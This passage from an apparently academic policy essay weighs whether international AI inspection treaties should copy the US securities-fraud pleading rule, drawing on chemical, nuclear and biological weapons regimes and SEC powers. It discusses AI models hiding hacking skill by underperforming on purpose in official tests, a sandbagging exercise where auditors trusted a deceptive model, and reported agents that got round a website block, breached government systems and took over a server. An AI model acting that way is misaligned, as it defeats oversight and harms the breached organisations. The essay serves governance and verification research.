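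OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the hearing and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because its staff saw the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said OpenAI had since begun monitoring training runs as they happened, which allowed it to report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

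None of this establishes deception. Albanese said the website had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around the block, which describes a break-in rather than a lie. No outside reviewer appears to have published an analysis of the agent's reasoning, so it is not known whether it tried to hide its actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) confirms that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and stayed silent until September. To prove that the company was deceptive, an accuser would still need to identify a false statement it made to the government in the meantime, or show that it kept quiet in order to mislead.

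### Could the accusers have shown a strong inference?

Under the securities test, a guilty explanation must be at least as convincing as any innocent one. The case against Volkswagen probably failed that test in May 2014 and passed it by the summer of 2015, before the company admitted anything. At first the regulators had two cars with surprising results and no evidence of what the engineers intended. A year later, they knew that even after a repair meant to solve the problem, Volkswagens still passed in the laboratory and failed on the road. They had also checked the company's explanations and found that none accounted for the results. By then, software that recognises a test was a better explanation than bad luck, and engineers are unlikely to write such software by accident. The regulators would still have struggled to say which managers knew about it.

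Volkswagen's admission came about 16 months after the road tests were published, and the company kept selling the cars for most of that time. The regulators could build their case because they could buy the product, rerun the official test and vary the conditions, and the BMW gave them a comparison. State A can do some of this with paid access to the model. But much of the inference against Volkswagen came from the failure of its explanations. It had to keep offering them because it needed the regulators' approval, whereas a developer in State B could decline to answer State A.

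Hugging Face could not have met the test on 16 July, because it didn't know whom to accuse. An OpenAI server name in its evidence would have helped, but a criminal who had broken into OpenAI or hijacked a customer's account might have left the same clue. Defense One notes that states may face this difficulty too, since AI agents could make it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Even with the transcripts, a claim that the agents deceived their human overseers would probably fail. Hugging Face would have a better argument that OpenAI was reckless, because OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. But Hugging Face could not have made that argument in July, because the supporting facts came from OpenAI's records. To bring a fraud claim, it would also have to identify a misleading statement.

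Australia had nothing to allege before 10 September. Once OpenAI's email arrived, the government could have argued that four weeks of silence suggested concealment. The innocent explanation, that the company was slow and contacted the wrong people, seems stronger, because OpenAI volunteered a breach that nobody else had noticed. It is harder to judge how often developers find such incidents and say nothing, since those cases would not become public. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and in most cases it is unclear whether the victim had already noticed.

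## What inspection treaties ask of an accusing state

American regulators could keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market until the company explained itself. State A has no such power over a developer in State B, so it would need a treaty that let it request an inspection. The agreements on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons offer four models.

| Procedure | Who decides | On what evidence | Time limit |
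|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it | The accuser's request, with "all appropriate information" | 12 hours to stop it |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force): on-site inspection | 30 of 51 Executive Council members must approve | Data from monitoring stations, states' own technical intelligence, or both | 96 hours to decide |
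| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): special inspection | The agency, if it finds a state's information inadequate | The state's declarations and explanations, and the agency's own findings | None fixed |
| Biological Weapons Convention: complaint | The UN Security Council | A complaint that should include all possible evidence | None fixed |

### A request that others must vote down

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of a breach. The accuser sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the convention. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser fill in anything missing.

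The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of its 41 members, which means at least 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It must let them in, though it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

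An accuser may not have to reveal much. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through an imaginary case in which the United States suspected a chemical plant in an invented country. A paediatrician had heard from a worker, whose name she didn't know, that the plant was making "gas warfare agents". American intelligence had also intercepted an argument between two managers about a shortage of ingredients, including one usable in nerve agents, and had infrared images of unusual activity at night.

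The imaginary request named the country, the airport where inspectors would land, the site, the suspected breaches and an American observer. The workshop's list of what the request contained included none of the intelligence behind it. A US judge would dismiss a securities complaint with so little support at once. The convention requires "all appropriate information" on which the concern is based, but no real request has shown how much the Director-General would insist on.

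The convention deals with false accusations mainly after the inspection. The council reviews the inspectors' report, considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can examine whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. Under US securities law, by contrast, an investor must justify the accusation before seeing any documents.

### Approval by a majority of the council

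The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It isn't in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. At least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an inspection, so an abstention would help the accused state, whereas under the chemical convention it helps the accuser.

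The test-ban treaty is also more specific about evidence. A request must be based on data from the treaty's worldwide monitoring stations, on technical information that a state has lawfully gathered with its own satellites and sensors, or on both. The paediatrician's story would not be enough by itself. State A's record of the break-in is closer to a measurement than to an informant's account, but a similar treaty would have to specify whether tests run by the accuser's own engineers count.

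Technical evidence can't determine how strict such a rule should be. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, an AI researcher and university executive, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, not on seismology. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

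### An agency that finds the answers inadequate

A state with a standard IAEA safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. The agency can seek a special inspection if it concludes that the information it has, including the state's explanations, isn't adequate for it to do its job. No other government has to accuse the state, and the agency doesn't have to claim that the state has broken any rule.

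In 1992, for example, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a material used in nuclear bombs, in a single operation. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that looked like nuclear waste stores, which might have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made.

The agency's head, Hans Blix, asked for access to both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, insisting that they were military facilities unrelated to its nuclear work. The agency's board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspections. The board took the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in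 June, but the inspectors never got into the two sites.

The agency easily met its own threshold because it could compare a declaration with physical samples, but it could then do little about a government that refused. A rule like this would still suit the claim against the AI developer better than one requiring proof of intent. The official testers could say that the developer's explanations don't account for the gap between the failed test and the later break-in, without claiming to know the cause. California's regulators did much the same with Volkswagen. But the testers would need something to compare, and today most developers don't have to declare much to an international body.

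### A complaint to the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system. Daley notes that negotiations to create one failed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, and that biotechnology makes such disputes harder because the same equipment can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. A state that believes another has broken the convention can complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The complaint should include all possible evidence supporting it, and members must cooperate with any investigation the council starts.

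Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. It submitted a large file of documents and alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories worked on public health. Russia proposed an investigation by a commission of the council's 15 members. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

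Russia needed nine votes and had persuaded only China, so the resolution's failure may have been a good result. However, a much stronger complaint would also have failed, because the United States, Britain and France can each veto a resolution like this. Of the four procedures, the convention's requires the most evidence from the accuser, and it leaves the decision to a body in which the accused may have a veto.

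### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

Tucker reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first five years, and none appears to have done so by late November 2026. This is despite the convention's low formal threshold, which should produce the most inspections.

Sudan is the main current test. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned the head of Sudan's army, alleging that his forces had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war, but it published no evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Sudan denied the charge and complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW. In a *Note Verbale* that June, the Permanent Mission of Mauritania to the OPCW (2025) asked the council to consider the matter under a milder clarification procedure, which requires the accused state to reply within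 10 days. In October, MyJoyOnline reported, Human Rights Watch called for an OPCW investigation that could include a challenge inspection.

Pressure on Sudan increased in 2026. Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026) reports that in July the American ambassador called on Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access" and dismissed the work of a Sudanese committee that had found no evidence. In September The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reported that former OPCW officials had examined newly published videos and documents and thought they looked like evidence of a chemical weapons programme, though one said there was too little to establish that the army had used the weapons. Any member could have asked for a challenge inspection, and Sudan would have had no right to refuse. In November the council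 was still considering requests for clarification.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 16 years. During that time, Tucker records, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention and Cuba accused the United States. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, credits the lack of requests to trust between members, which is hard to believe given these accusations.

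#### Political cost

Tucker expected any request to be influenced by politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and the fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. The first request would also attract great attention and set a precedent, so it may have become harder to make over time.

Fear of offending the accused can't fully explain why states don't request challenge inspections, however. In April 2018 chlorine killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. They were willing to confront Syria, so something else must have stopped them from asking. The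 United States has also publicly accused Sudan and imposed several rounds of sanctions, so it has already suffered most of the diplomatic harm that an accusation brings.

The risk of retaliation is a more convincing deterrent to requesting an inspection. The United States has many military and commercial sites that it would not want foreign inspectors to enter. A government in State A with its own AI developers might hesitate for the same reason.

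#### Fear of a clean result

An inspection that finds nothing can leave the accuser worse off than if there had been no inspection. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and would at best find suspicious discrepancies. He also warned that an unconvincing first inspection could make the convention less of a deterrent.

One of the sites that the missiles hit in 2018 was the Barzah research centre, which OPCW inspectors had visited twice the year before under a special arrangement for Syria. They reported no banned chemicals in their samples and no activity that broke the convention. Critics of the strikes could then ask why the allies had bombed a site that inspectors had cleared, although the reports didn't show that the centre was innocent. Greengarden points out that Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit and that the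 inspectors didn't see every area. The centre could also have kept chlorine, which has many legal uses.

Sudan's government already treats the lack of evidence as a point in its favor. In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that no state had given her staff detailed information about the allegations. *OIAC* (2026), a report by Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, presented her remark as a sign that the accusations lacked proof. An inspection that found no chlorine two years after the alleged attacks would give Sudan a much stronger argument, even if the army had used chlorine.

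#### Powerful allies

The Syrian government had the support of Russia and Iran. More generally, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. Their article came out of a research workshop Uppsala University held in April 2026.

An ally can't easily block the inspection itself, because Russia would have needed 31 votes to do so. It could still punish the accuser in other ways or veto any sanctions proposed afterwards in the Security Council. The accuser might reasonably conclude that even proof would change little. This explanation fits Syria well but is less persuasive for Sudan. *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (The National, 2026) reports that in November a new group of African members of the Executive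 Council replaced one that had included Sudan. This suggests that Sudan's diplomatic protection has limits.

#### Evidence that the accuser won't share

The United States told the OPCW in July that its "rigorous, independent technical analysis" had established Sudan's guilt, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Four months later Dallafior still had no details, although she had said that states could provide them in confidence. The United States may want to protect a source, or its evidence may be weaker than it claims. Either would make it reluctant to file a request that must include the information behind its concern.

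States also have easier options than a challenge inspection. After reports of chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions without any member having to request one. Britain accuses Russia outright of using banned chemicals in Ukraine, but in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* it said the "necessary next step" was for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

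No single explanation fits every case, and governments rarely give their reasons. Fear of an inconclusive inspection seems to apply most widely, because it could deter even an accuser who is confident, powerful and willing to offend. If so, lowering the threshold for AI inspections would not be enough to get accusers to request them. If inspectors found a stockpile of nerve agent in Sudan, the government couldn't explain it as a misunderstanding. State A would have even more reason to fear an inconclusive result, since inspectors with full access to the model might still be unable to say why it failed the official test.

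### What the AI proposals would inspect

Three recent proposals adapt these procedures to AI. All rely mainly on monitoring the computing power that developers use to train and run models, because large data centres are easier to find and measure than a model's abilities.

#### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections that don't depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. A new international body would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and developers could volunteer data from their own systems. Unusual patterns of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. States could also request inspections, and the largest facilities would receive routine visits.

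This would avoid several of the problems that have kept the chemical procedure from being used. No government would have to reveal an intelligence source or take the blame for a false alarm. A neutral inspectorate's findings might also be harder to dismiss as political. There is some support for this in *Who Watches?*, in which Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in arms-control agreements. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 arrangements designed for challenges, but only 21% of all the arrangements. These figures count what treaties provide for, so they can't show which inspectors would be more effective.

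The proposed trigger would miss State A's case. A model can hide its hacking skill during a test without using an unusual amount of electricity, and the developer can mislead testers without buying more chips. The same idea could work with a different signal, such as a repeated gap between a model's results in official tests and on identical tasks after release. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating their triggers to future work. Calibration would be especially difficult with a behavioural signal, because honest models can also do much better under new conditions.

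#### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ mathematical operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

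Members could request a challenge inspection based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the accused state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no state would face more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

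Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the chemical convention, but they changed the voting rule that makes the convention's threshold so low. Their council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own developers, and if State A were any other country, it would have to persuade both. "Credible information" may be an easy standard of evidence to meet, but meeting it would help State A little if State B had a veto.

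The draft requires consensus for an inspection but not for an attack. A member with "credible evidence" that another was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty could sabotage or destroy the other's computing hardware, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Such attacks are supposed to be a last resort, normally after sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, but a member that failed to get consensus for an inspection could still attack later. The missile strikes on Syria show what states may do when they have little faith in an inspection.

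The challenge procedure concerns activities that bring superintelligence closer, so it might not cover a hidden hacking skill. Other parts of the draft are more relevant to deception. The developer would have to report its code and data before an approved training run. The treaty's technical body could request saved versions of the model, order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour, and later run its own tests on the finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest that these reviews could look for unexpected behaviour and examine the training data.

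For a model covered by these rules, inspectors could already have the saved version that State A would need, and State A would not have to accuse anyone. But the tests are mainly for deciding whether the treaty's limits need changing. Unless the treaty's testers also trained the model or examined its internals, it could mislead them by performing badly on purpose, as it misled the official testers. The draft also protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations, which would help with the claim against the developer.

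#### Declared training runs

Daley imagines a more limited agreement between the United States and China. Both would keep developing AI, but would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with other information and, "when evidence suggests noncompliance", request access to a site under limits that protect secrets. He also calls for a rapid challenge process, because finding a secret run after the developer has copied the finished model would be too late for a warning.

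Daley doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or who would rule on a disputed request, but he explains why the two countries would struggle to agree. Each would fear that its rival could learn its secrets from the monitoring data, so it would limit what it shares. Opponents of the agreement could use the added uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology might not break the cycle, since it would also make spying easier.

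His agreement would not cover deception by a model, and he acknowledges that it would govern a warning sign rather than "capability itself". A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which involves no new training run to declare. Inspectors could catch a developer that lied about the size of a run by comparing its declaration with the chip records.

The claim against State A's developer could fit the same pattern if a treaty required developers to declare their internal test results and which version they gave the official testers. An accuser would then need grounds to think a declaration was false or incomplete, and inspectors could compare it with the company's files. The claim against the model would still be much harder to inspect, because a developer could honestly declare every result without knowing that its model was holding back.

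## Whether the reasons for the securities rule apply to AI claims

None of the inspection treaties requires an accuser to show a strong inference of intent, as American investors must. Someone who wanted to bring that rule into an AI treaty could argue as follows:

1. Access to internal evidence is costly to the accused, even when the accusation is false.
2. Without a threshold, accusers would abuse their right to access.
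3. In most cases where the accusation is true, the accuser can meet the threshold with outside evidence.
4. An accuser should therefore have to meet a threshold before gaining access.

Congress relied on the points about cost and abuse when it passed the 1995 Act. Weiss made the point about true claims when he doubted that the Act would block many sound suits. The argument depends on Weiss's point, because if only cost and abuse mattered, the best threshold would be one that nobody could meet.

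### What the accused could lose

A company that must open its files to investors mainly loses money, but it knows roughly how much it has spent and it keeps its business. An AI developer could lose control of its product, because anyone who copies the weight files can run the model without paying for its training or keeping its safeguards. The developer might never learn of the theft, since copying leaves the original files in place.

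In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues described a tradeoff between transparency and security that affects many agreements of this kind. The more a state reveals to show that it is complying, the more a rival learns about its strengths and weaknesses. They considered it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data, and the same problem applies to weights. Inspectors who visit a data centre also learn where its chips are, which matters if an army depends on them.

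Inspections can also provide cover for spying. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. He had some reason to worry. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams.

The harm from disclosure depends on what the inspectors see. Training records could be as valuable to a rival as the weights, because they would help it build its next model as well as run this one. A dated test report, or a manager's message acknowledging its receipt, reveals much less. State B's developer would therefore usually lose less by answering the claim that its staff lied than by answering the claim that its model did.

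In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) looked at how one country could test another's model. Some AI chips might protect both sides, because they can run a test that both countries have approved while hiding each side's data from the other. But Scher and Thiergart warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, which is the kind of attacker State B would have in mind. Chips may have improved since 2024, but a developer would want evidence of that before trusting them with its weights.

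An honest developer might also bear these burdens and still not clear its name. Harack and colleagues note that a state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. If the model can't hack, the developer could disclose everything and still not convince State A. A company that investors sue can at least pay to end the case. *A Case-By-Case Approach to Pleading Scienter*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, observes that securities suits that survive a motion to dismiss almost always settle, whatever their merits.

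Access is therefore costlier to an AI developer than to an ordinary company, at least if it includes the weights or the training methods.

### What a state gains from a false accusation

An investor who forces a company to spend $8 million on discovery doesn't receive that money. State A, however, could gain exactly what State B's developer loses as soon as State A's inspectors saw the material, even if they later found the accusation false.

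State A could benefit from an accusation without learning any secrets, because the accusation might frighten away the developer's foreign customers, delay its next model or justify a ban on its products. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that the American vocabulary of AI safety already doubles as industrial policy, because it protects some companies and makes export controls look respectable. Dong accepts that the risks are real, but says it is hard to tell a safety concern from an attempt to exclude a competitor when both are expressed in the same words. Dong teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and presents one side's view of the rivalry; American officials could say the same about an accusation from Beijing.

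A treaty could penalise accusations made in bad faith, but somebody would have to prove that State A knew its claim was false, and State A would hold the evidence. The treaty body would face the same problem that State A faces with the developer. A simpler rule would charge the accuser a fee whenever inspectors found nothing. But this would also punish honest accusers, who already have reason to fear an inconclusive inspection. And no plausible fee would come close to the value of a leading model's weights.

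Reciprocity is a better restraint, but it works unevenly. If State A has advanced developers of its own, State B can respond to an accusation by accusing them. A country without such developers has much less to fear from retaliation, and it might gain the most from a copy of someone else's model.

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, which suggests that states accuse too rarely rather than too often. By contrast, investors filed nearly one securities fraud suit per trading day in 1998, according to *A Case-By-Case Approach to Pleading Scienter*. Investors' lawyers can earn large fees from a settlement, whereas a government that makes a false accusation damages relations with a country it must keep dealing with. But few chemical plants hold secrets as valuable as a leading model's weights, so the convention's record is only modest reassurance that states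 won't accuse too often over AI.

Also, a threshold probably would not stop a determined abuser. Suppose State A runs 20 separate comparisons on an honest model, each with a 5% chance of producing a suspicious gap by accident. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one such gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. State A could report that comparison and omit the other 19. An investor has less opportunity to do this, because a company publishes only one set of results each quarter. The treaty could require accusers to disclose every test they ran, but State B would struggle to check that they had.

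### Whether true accusations would get through

Corporate fraud is often discovered because it is hard to sustain. A company that invents sales receives no cash from them, so it may have to invent more the following year. Eventually it runs short of money, its share price collapses and it has to restate its accounts. Several employees may have helped or ignored the fraud, and any of them might talk.

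A model that hides a skill doesn't face the same pressure, because it can fail next year's test as easily as this year's and no shortfall builds up in the meantime. The nearest equivalent to a collapse in the share price is an incident, or a customer's discovery that the model can do something the testers thought it couldn't. Selling the model makes such discoveries more likely, and State A's engineers made theirs as ordinary paying users. But if the model also hides the skill from customers, or the developer uses the model only internally, nobody outside the company may ever see the skill.

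Developers sometimes volunteer bad news, as OpenAI did when it told Australia about the Medicare breach. Such disclosures are the closest counterpart to a restatement, but they depend on the developer finding the problem. A developer can't correct a false report about its model if the model has deceived the developer too.

Human insiders are as useful for exposing a developer that lied to testers as for exposing a company that faked its accounts. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify a wide range of claims about AI, including claims about the models themselves. However, a model can deceive without a human accomplice, so every employee could answer State A's questions truthfully without knowing what the model had done.

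Skilled deception also leaves less evidence to find. In the sandbagging game, the auditors ended their first phase trusting a deceptive model, Cedar, the most. Skilled financial fraud is hard to detect too, and Bernard Madoff deceived his investors for decades. But he needed new money to pay investors who withdrew theirs, and his scheme collapsed in 2008 when too many asked to withdraw at once. A model that hides a skill has no similar obligations that could expose it.

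State A's chance of meeting the threshold depends largely on whether it must show intent. Harack and colleagues left agreements about beliefs or intentions out of their study because such claims may leave no evidence that another state could observe. If a treaty copied the securities rule and required a strong inference of intent, State A would probably be unable to support that inference about the model, and would need an insider to support it about the developer. It would have a much better chance if it only had to show that a gap on identical tasks recurred and that the developer couldn't explain it.

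The claim that most true accusations would satisfy the rule is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It isn't well established even for securities fraud, because nobody can count the frauds that were never discovered.

### The regulator that can look first

The securities rule binds private investors but not the SEC, which can examine a company's records before deciding whether it has a case. Under the statute, as set out in OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 78U*, the SEC may investigate as it considers necessary to find out whether someone has broken or is about to break securities law. It can demand any records it considers relevant from anywhere in the United States. If a company refuses, the SEC can ask a court to order it to comply, and refusing without just cause is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

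The U.S. Supreme Court gave a classic explanation of why agencies have such powers in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which concerned another regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and had accepted their reports that they were complying. A little over four years later, it demanded much more detailed reports. Two companies refused, arguing that the FTC hadn't accused them of any violation and was on a "fishing expedition".

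Justice Robert Jackson assumed that they were right about the fishing and ruled for the FTC anyway. He accepted that if the FTC had asked a court to order the reports, the court could have required some evidence of a probable violation. But he compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking it. The agency's demand must still be within its authority, be reasonably definite and concern relevant information, and a company can challenge it in court.

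Most judges have also declined to apply the strong-inference test when the SEC goes on to sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire cited many of their decisions in *SEC v. Patel* (2008). The SEC had accused former executives of the network equipment maker Cabletron of taking part in a scheme that inflated revenue by at least $48 million. Piyush Patel, the former chief executive, argued that the SEC had to meet the same test as an investor. The judge disagreed and discounted two contrary decisions from Massachusetts because nobody seemed to have disputed the point in those cases. The SEC still had to describe the alleged fraud in detail and give facts that made it reasonable to believe Patel knew about it, but that is much easier for an agency that could demand the company's records before suing.

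The SEC does have an internal check. Morrison Foerster's *Take it to the Top* explains that since March 2025 its staff have needed approval from its commissioners, whom the president appoints, to issue subpoenas. According to another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, the staff must submit a memorandum describing the investigation and why they need subpoena power. Without approval, they can still ask a company to cooperate voluntarily and request information from brokers and other firms registered with the SEC.

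Even a check of this type may reduce the number of investigations. The SEC loosened its check in 2009 by letting its enforcement director approve the orders that authorise subpoenas. The number of orders rose from 233 to 496 in the first year, according to Pryor Cashman. The financial crisis had also given the SEC more to investigate. Morrison Foerster calculates that the SEC brought an average of about 770 enforcement actions a year in the following decade, up from 610 in the decade before, but notes that larger budgets and more staff could also explain the increase.

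In the Tellabs case, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that sound private suits were "an essential supplement" to official enforcement. Rejecting some true private claims does less harm if a public body can still pursue them. The SEC can miss fraud too, as it did when it investigated Madoff's firm before the collapse. But a treaty that copied only the rule for investors would provide no other way to pursue a true accusation that failed the threshold.

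### Who could play the SEC's part

State A is a government, but its position is closer to the investor's than to the SEC's, because it may gain from the accusation and has no legal power over a company in State B. An international counterpart to the SEC would need to be reasonably independent of both states and able to obtain the records without first having to show deception. The UN Security Council is a poor candidate because State B or an ally might have a veto.

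#### State B's own regulator

American law already allows this kind of cooperation. According to the statute on OpenJurist, a foreign securities regulator can ask the SEC to collect evidence for its own investigation, even if the conduct would be legal in the United States. In deciding whether to help, the SEC must consider whether the foreign regulator has agreed to give it similar help and whether helping would harm the American public interest.

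An AI treaty could let State A make a similar request. State B's regulator could compel the developer to produce its files and then choose what to pass on to State A, so the weights would not have to leave State B. This could work well if the developer had deceived State B too. But if State B valued the hidden skill or wanted to protect a leading domestic company, its regulator could decline the request or report that it had found nothing.

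#### The official testers

The salt case suggests a role for the testers who originally cleared the model. The FTC needed no new evidence because it was checking whether an earlier assurance still held. A treaty could give official testers the same right to return to a developer, see its later test results and compare the version on sale with the one they examined. State A could send them its record of the break-in, but they wouldn't have to decide whether it supported a strong inference.

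Other governments would have to trust these testers. Dong writes that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that Washington finds little comfort in a safety pledge outsiders can't verify. Dong proposes continuous, independent checks that rivals design together. Accusations would then matter less, because inspectors would already have a reason to be there.

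#### An international inspectorate

An agency like the IAEA would be more independent of State B and wouldn't have to allege deception. But it couldn't imprison anyone for refusing access. As North Korea showed in 1993, such an agency depends on other states to penalize refusal.

Somebody would also have to authorise its investigations, as the commissioners do at the SEC. If national representatives voted on each one, State A would again have to persuade governments that might have their own reasons to refuse. Alternatively, the inspectors could decide, and State B could appeal quickly to a panel of judges. Following the salt case, the panel would ask whether the request was relevant, specific and allowed by the treaty, but not whether the developer was probably guilty.

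### Spies, and secrets that nobody can return

A defender of the threshold could answer that State A doesn't need an SEC because it has intelligence services. A capable government can intercept a company's messages or recruit agents inside it, which investors can't do, so it might meet a standard that most private plaintiffs couldn't.

Harack and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Satellite images can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. Security practices change, so a source that works one year may be useless the next. Even great powers with excellent hackers can't count on seeing enough of each other's projects. A state that learns of a violation may keep quiet to protect its sources. Smaller countries may have no useful intelligence on a foreign developer.

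To find out why the model failed the official test, State A's spies would probably have to steal its logs or weights. If State A could meet the threshold only by theft, the threshold would encourage the harm it is meant to prevent. Good intelligence also weakens the argument that inspections give too much away because, as Harack and colleagues point out, an inspection gives nothing more away if a rival's spies already know everything it would reveal.

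The objection that access can't be undone is harder to answer. If a court lets an investor see documents too early, it can order her to return them and forbid her to use them elsewhere. But no order can make State A's engineers forget how a rival trained its model, and nobody could be sure that they had deleted every copy of the weights. If the treaty body wrongly refuses access, by contrast, State A can try again with better evidence.

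A wrongful refusal can also do permanent harm. While State A looks for more evidence, the developer may delete the version the testers examined, or somebody may use the hidden skill in a real attack. A duty to preserve records from the date of the accusation would help prevent the deletion but not the attack.

Access cannot be undone, so it makes sense to demand substantial evidence before anyone from State A handles the weights or studies the training methods. But that is a poor reason to demand as much evidence before a neutral inspector checks whether the developer's managers had received a report that the model could hack.

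## How a threshold changes detection and deterrence

An access threshold spares some honest developers an inspection and leaves some deceptive models unexamined. It may also change how many developers are willing to risk deception. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows how these effects connect, and studies of American securities suits provide a partial test.

### A model with two stages

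Three things must happen before inspectors expose a deceptive model. Someone has to accuse it, the accuser has to meet the threshold, and the inspectors have to find the deception once they have access. Let q be the chance of an accusation, s₁ the chance that the accuser then meets the threshold, and s₂ the chance that inspectors with access expose the model. The overall chance of exposure is

P = q × s₁ × s₂

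Deception isn't worthwhile for the developer if its gain is smaller than the sanction multiplied by P, the probability of being sanctioned. This assumes that the developer roughly knows P and cares only about its average profit.

Suppose governments have accused 100 models, of which 20 are deceptive. Their evidence meets the threshold for 40% of the deceptive models and 10% of the honest ones, so inspectors examine 8 of each. Suppose also that the inspectors flag 80% of the deceptive models they examine and 5% of the honest ones. This is far more accurate than the auditors were in the sandbagging game. On average, the inspectors correctly flag 6.4 models and wrongly flag 0.4. Without a threshold, they would examine all 100 models, and on average they would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 4.

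Now suppose that deceptive developers learn what evidence accusers rely on and hide it, so that only 10% of the deceptive models meet the threshold. Inspectors then examine 2 deceptive models and 8 honest ones.

| Rule | Inspections | True findings | False findings | Chance of exposing an accused deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Threshold | 16 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 32% |
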